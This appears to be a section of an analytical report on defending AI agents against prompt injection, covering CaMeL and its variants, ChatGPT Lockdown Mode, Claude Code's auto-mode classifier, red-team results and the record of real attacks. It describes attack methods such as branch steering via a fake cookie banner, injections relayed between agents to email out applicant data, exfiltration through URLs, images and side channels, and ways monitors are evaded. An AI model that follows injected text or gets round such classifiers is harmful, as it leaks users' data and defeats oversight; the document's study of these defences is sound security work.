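The most common objection to such agents is that they get less done. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This supports the hope of CaMeL's designers that better planners will lose less. The test ran with no security policies, so it measured only the loss from planning before seeing any data. Policies that block calls or stop to ask the user would lower the completion rate further. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only adjust prompts or filter text.

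Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the agent had committed to a plan too early. In some cases, only a tool's result showed that another step was needed, and the program had no branch for it. In others, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the coordinator's program continued anyway.

Some tasks fit even less well, because the untrusted text contains the steps. An assistant cannot plan how to carry out the requests in an email before anyone has read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that this is rare for an email and calendar assistant, where outsiders' text should seldom decide which actions to take. To tell regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant needs a plan that can handle a list of unknown length, but it does not need to follow instructions in the list. They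 concede that an agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer look at the results and judge whether it needs another query.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem the hardest to plan for in advance, since they normally inspect the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a branch for each situation it could predict. At each fork, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and its answer can only select one of the existing branches. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

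This design reportedly keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent, and it counts a task as done if any of five separately written plans worked. With a single plan, the share was 28%. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. FIDES, a Microsoft system that hides tool results from the planner but consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many for similar results.

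Branches in a plan also give the attacker a new target. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. They tried two countermeasures, checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but neither stopped it reliably. Policies like the one that protects Bob's document are hard to apply here because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

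### Gaps in the tracking

A guarantee for one agent also does not necessarily hold for a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an injection. The coordinating agent never read the injection, but its program pasted the summary into a message for the notification agent, which treated the message as its user's instructions. The notification agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

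The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense, so the near-zero rates are weaker evidence than the explanation of why the attack cannot work. On AssetOpsBench, the extra separation lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

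Information can also escape without anyone copying it. For example, a plan might send "yes" if the private notes mention a merger and "no" if they do not. Neither word comes from the notes, but the recipient learns whether they mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* identifies this kind of branching as a gap in ordinary tagging. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the conditions they depend on, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work showing that the interpreter can still miss some of those dependencies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that a secret can also leak through the number of times a loop runs, an error message or the time a task takes.

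### Who writes the policies

CaMeL protects Bob's document only if someone has written a sensible rule for sending email. Its designers acknowledge that users must write and maintain these policies, and that people who are asked for approval too often grow tired and agree to everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him nervous. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of tools. They propose shared rule libraries and three levels of risk, so that reading a calendar needs only a basic check while a bank transfer needs strong approval. This would reduce the number of approval requests, but someone must still assign each action to the right level.

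CaMeL also checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan may run for a long time before a policy stops its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues address this weakness with CaMeLoT, which maps all the paths the program could take and checks them before any tool runs. It can therefore enforce rules about a whole task, such as that nobody disconnects a computer from the network without prior approval. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the Privileged LLM tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. It also uses an LLM to help translate plain-language requirements into formal rules, and if a rule is translated badly, checking it correctly does not provide the intended protection.

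### Harm without a tool call

All these designs restrict the agent's actions, but an attacker may need only the user's trust. In the dual-LLM pattern, the Controller displays a summary that the Quarantined LLM wrote after reading hostile text, so the summary may be false. In 2023 Willison also imagined a summary that shows the user a block of encoded private data and promises a funny picture to anyone who pastes it into a certain website. The user would then send out the data himself, even though the developer had removed the agent's outbound channel.

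Tallam and Miller propose screening everything the agent shows its user for suspicious links and instructions, which brings back a statistical filter. Willison generally distrusts such filters, but he thought a model that warns users about copy-and-paste tricks might be a useful exception, because a needless warning does little damage. The screening would still miss some attacks, and it would do little about a summary that is false but contains no suspicious links or instructions.

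### Limits in deployed products

Companies have brought the simplest of these ideas to widely used products by restricting outbound communication. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, at first for organisations, and began offering it to personal accounts in June. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the optional setting turns off features including live web browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads. Administrators can keep selected apps running, but Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that apps with network access can leak data too.

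OpenAI does not present the setting as a complete defense against prompt injection. An injection in a saved copy of a web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and distort its answer, but the setting blocks network requests that could send the user's data to an attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk and accepts that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison welcomed the setting because no AI model decides what to block. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

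Anthropic set a narrower limit on the tool it released to developers in September 2025 that lets Claude open web pages. Claude can open an address that the user supplied or a search returned, but not one it composed itself. An attacker therefore cannot simply tell Claude to add private data to the end of a web address and visit it. Developers can also restrict the tool to approved sites.

Deterministic rules like these can be incomplete. Salesforce allowed its agent's answers to load images only from approved domains, but the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and showed that it could receive customer data. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found a gap in Claude's rules and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by restricting which links the tool may follow. The corrected tool rejects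 the links it no longer allows however the attacker words the request, unlike a model trained to refuse the same trick.

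## The reply that models and monitors are becoming safe enough

Fixed limits make agents less useful, so developers have a reason to relax them if models and monitors fail rarely enough. People who take this view can accept that prompt injection has no complete fix, but they need to show that the remaining risk is small compared with the value of agents and smaller than the risk of what people would otherwise do. They gained much better evidence for this in 2026.

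### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer, and in its manual mode it asks the user to approve them. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, replacing those requests with automated checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Separate probes scan web pages, files and tool results for hidden instructions, and add a warning to what Claude reads if they find any. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

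These checks are statistical. Even the rule that the classifier should never approve a command that sends secrets outside depends on the classifier detecting such commands.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack the system with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would, for example, have leaked sensitive data or committed fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, apparently making 720 attempts per model, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) when it ran in the rival agent Codex with Codex's own automatic reviewer. With full access and no reviewer, the success rate was 19.03%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, which could change the result.

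The zero result is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts in 2,160 across the three models. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode added.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

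### What zero in 720 shows

Suppose that attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten different scenarios. Counting each scenario once gives *n* = 72 and a bound of about 4%.

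Earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6 show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. VentureBeat reported that, in a test of an agent that operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain within a few dozen tries. Evidently some targets were much harder to compromise than others.

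Neither bound covers an adaptive attacker, because both assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. This reasonably simulates an attacker who reuses old attacks. A more patient attacker would tune the attack against the current model and its monitor, as *The Attacker Moves Second* did.

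Anthropic's Cat Wu had already told Willison on stage in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Responding to the published figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the claim but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, using a command that steals the user's data. Developers follow instructions of this form every day, so a classifier has little basis for flagging the command, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would catch it. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

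Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported defeating auto mode in most of his trials. The samples were small, at five runs each according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's correction that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. He agreed with Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys.

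### Scores in the system cards

AI companies also report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own automated attacks and from Gray Swan, a company that collects successful attacks through public competitions. The Decoder reported Gray Swan results from the card for Claude Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026) reported a test of coding agents from the card for Claude Fable 5.

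| Model | Test | Attack success | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | 2.09% (Opus 4.8) |

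Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so the table can't be used to compare one company's models with the other's. But each company's newer model failed less than half as often as an older one, on both outside and internal tests, which is strong evidence that training has at least some effect.

Astra's two results also show how much a score depends on the attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, about 3% of targets would fall within 15 attempts, but 8.5% fell to Gray Swan's attacks. One possible reason is that OpenAI uses the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train its models and to run the internal evaluation. A model may do better against the kind of attack it was trained against.

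*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives some support to this worry. It compared two tools that generate injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training data. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

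The study compares two trained models with each other, so it does not show that training made either one worse than no training, although news reports summarised it as more training making agents easier to hijack. Copies trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four combinations of model and training method, but only the Qwen result just described shows a wide gap, of 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three combinations, the copies differed by one or two tasks out of 40, once in favour of the larger collection. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, and Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model.

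He and colleagues suspect that a tool rewarded only for success finds one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is finished, and then rewords it thousands of times. Their own tool gives an extra reward for attacks that use a new strategy. It produced the largest collection of attacks for both models tested, and training on that collection gave the lowest hijack rate in all four combinations. So the size of a collection was not the problem, and variety probably helped, although the collections differed in other ways too. When they also used an improved training method, an attacker with about 250 attempts per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against each of three models. Before training, the rate for one of them, gpt-oss-20b, was 92.5%. The attacker was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

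The study therefore supports training as a defence, but the number of attacks a company advertises having trained on is weak evidence of safety unless the attacks differ in kind. The companies do not claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that it was unlikely to disappear soon (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats*, 2025), and two months later the company introduced Lockdown Mode. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

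### Building with unreliable materials

In September 2025 *The Economist* proposed that AI developers learn from engineers who cannot trust their materials. Such engineers build in redundancy, so that a bridge stands even if some of its parts are weak. A company could likewise accept that its model will sometimes fail, and add enough other checks that one failure does no harm. Auto mode is built somewhat like this, since an injection succeeds only if it gets past the probes, deceives the model and leads to a command that the classifier allows.

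Multiplying the failure rates of several checks gives far too low an estimate of how many attacks will pass them all. If three checks each missed 5% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 8,000 would pass all three. Willison objects that an adversary, unlike a material such as the steel in a girder, seeks out the weak point. An attacker can vary a text until it passes every check. Checks built from similar models may also share blind spots, in which case their failures would not be independent.

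Redundancy still makes an attack harder, and it works best when the layers fail for different reasons. For instance, a firewall that blocks every unapproved address still works after malicious text has got past both the model and the classifier. *The Economist*'s analogy is sound if at least one of the redundant parts is like this firewall, which is close to what Willison recommends.

### People are deceived too

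Companies already give authority to employees who can be tricked. Staff pay false invoices and reveal passwords to callers posing as the IT department, yet companies don't demand proof that an accountant can never be deceived. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI made the same comparison in March 2026, and now views prompt injection much as it views social engineering, in which attackers manipulate employees.

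As the comparison suggests, workers can be useful even if they can be deceived. But businesses manage this risk largely by limiting what any one employee can do. They require a second signature on large payments and give people access only to the files they need. An agent designed on the same principle would have the restrictions that Willison asks for.

In other respects an agent is riskier than an employee. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so an injection that works against one company's agent may work against many others. An attacker can also buy access to that model and test attacks in private, whereas repeated attempts to trick one accountant would probably arouse suspicion. However, a developer who discovers a successful attack can retrain the model or update its monitor for every customer at once, which no company can do with its staff.

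People are also the usual safeguard for agents, since both Meta's Rule of Two and CaMeL's policies refer difficult cases to a human. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that this safeguard is weak when requests are routine. The testers did coding work in a test environment and approved Claude's commands as they went. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

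The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding human approval of every command on top of the classifier would have helped very little. Testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking less often should therefore help, but even early in a session testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

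These testers were not protecting their own code and may have been more careless than a developer at work. Real users do not look very vigilant either, since they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this is weak evidence because most of those commands are presumably safe. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than danger, yet the rate suggests that people read a proposal more carefully when it comes up rarely and explains what the agent intends.

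Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also covers accidents more than attacks.

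Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The classifier would make a company safer if it now relies on tired developers clicking "approve". But the tester study did not measure how often the classifier fails against someone who is trying to beat it, and a company needs to know that before deciding whether to give an agent its customer database.

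### The record of harm

If prompt injection is as dangerous as Willison says, there should be victims. He predicted a major breach in 2025 and, for 2026, "a challenger disaster" in the security of coding agents. The phrase refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after earlier flights had returned safely despite a known problem with its seals. In August 2026 Willison wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year, so he evidently did not think such a disaster had happened yet.

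Defenders of current agents can point out that many people have been running them with little protection. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. If attackers could easily make money from injections, these users should have suffered conspicuous losses.

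Attackers are trying to exploit agents through prompt injection. In March, Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of injections against agents. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites in July with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing their own injection tools by August. However, neither the websites nor the tools show that any agent has sent a payment or that criminals have stolen anything.

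Researchers' demonstrations are another kind of evidence. They can show that products were vulnerable, but not how often anyone exploited them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and the stored memory that some agents keep between sessions.

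Losses are also hard to count. A deceived agent may finish the user's task while also sending out a file, leaving nothing for the user to notice. A company that later finds that someone is using its stolen passwords may never learn that an agent leaked them. The public record as of December 2026 therefore provides firm evidence of attempts and vulnerabilities but a poor basis for estimating the damage.

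Even a reliably low count would be ambiguous, because the number of successful attacks is roughly the product of three quantities:

sessions × share of sessions that meet an attack × success rate

Better models and monitors reduce the success rate of attacks, but the share of sessions that are attacked depends on how many criminals think agents are worth attacking. Few losses could mean that defences are strong, or that most agents have not yet encountered a serious attack. At a success rate of 0.1%, which is lower than several of the system-card figures, a million attacked sessions would still produce 1,000 successful attacks.

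Willison uses the comparison with *Challenger* to warn against treating a run without accidents as evidence of safety. This makes his view hard to test, because a year without a serious incident is consistent with both a safe system and an unsafe one that has been lucky. His deadline of the end of 2026 allows a partial check, but a missed deadline would be stronger evidence against his timing than against the flaw he describes.
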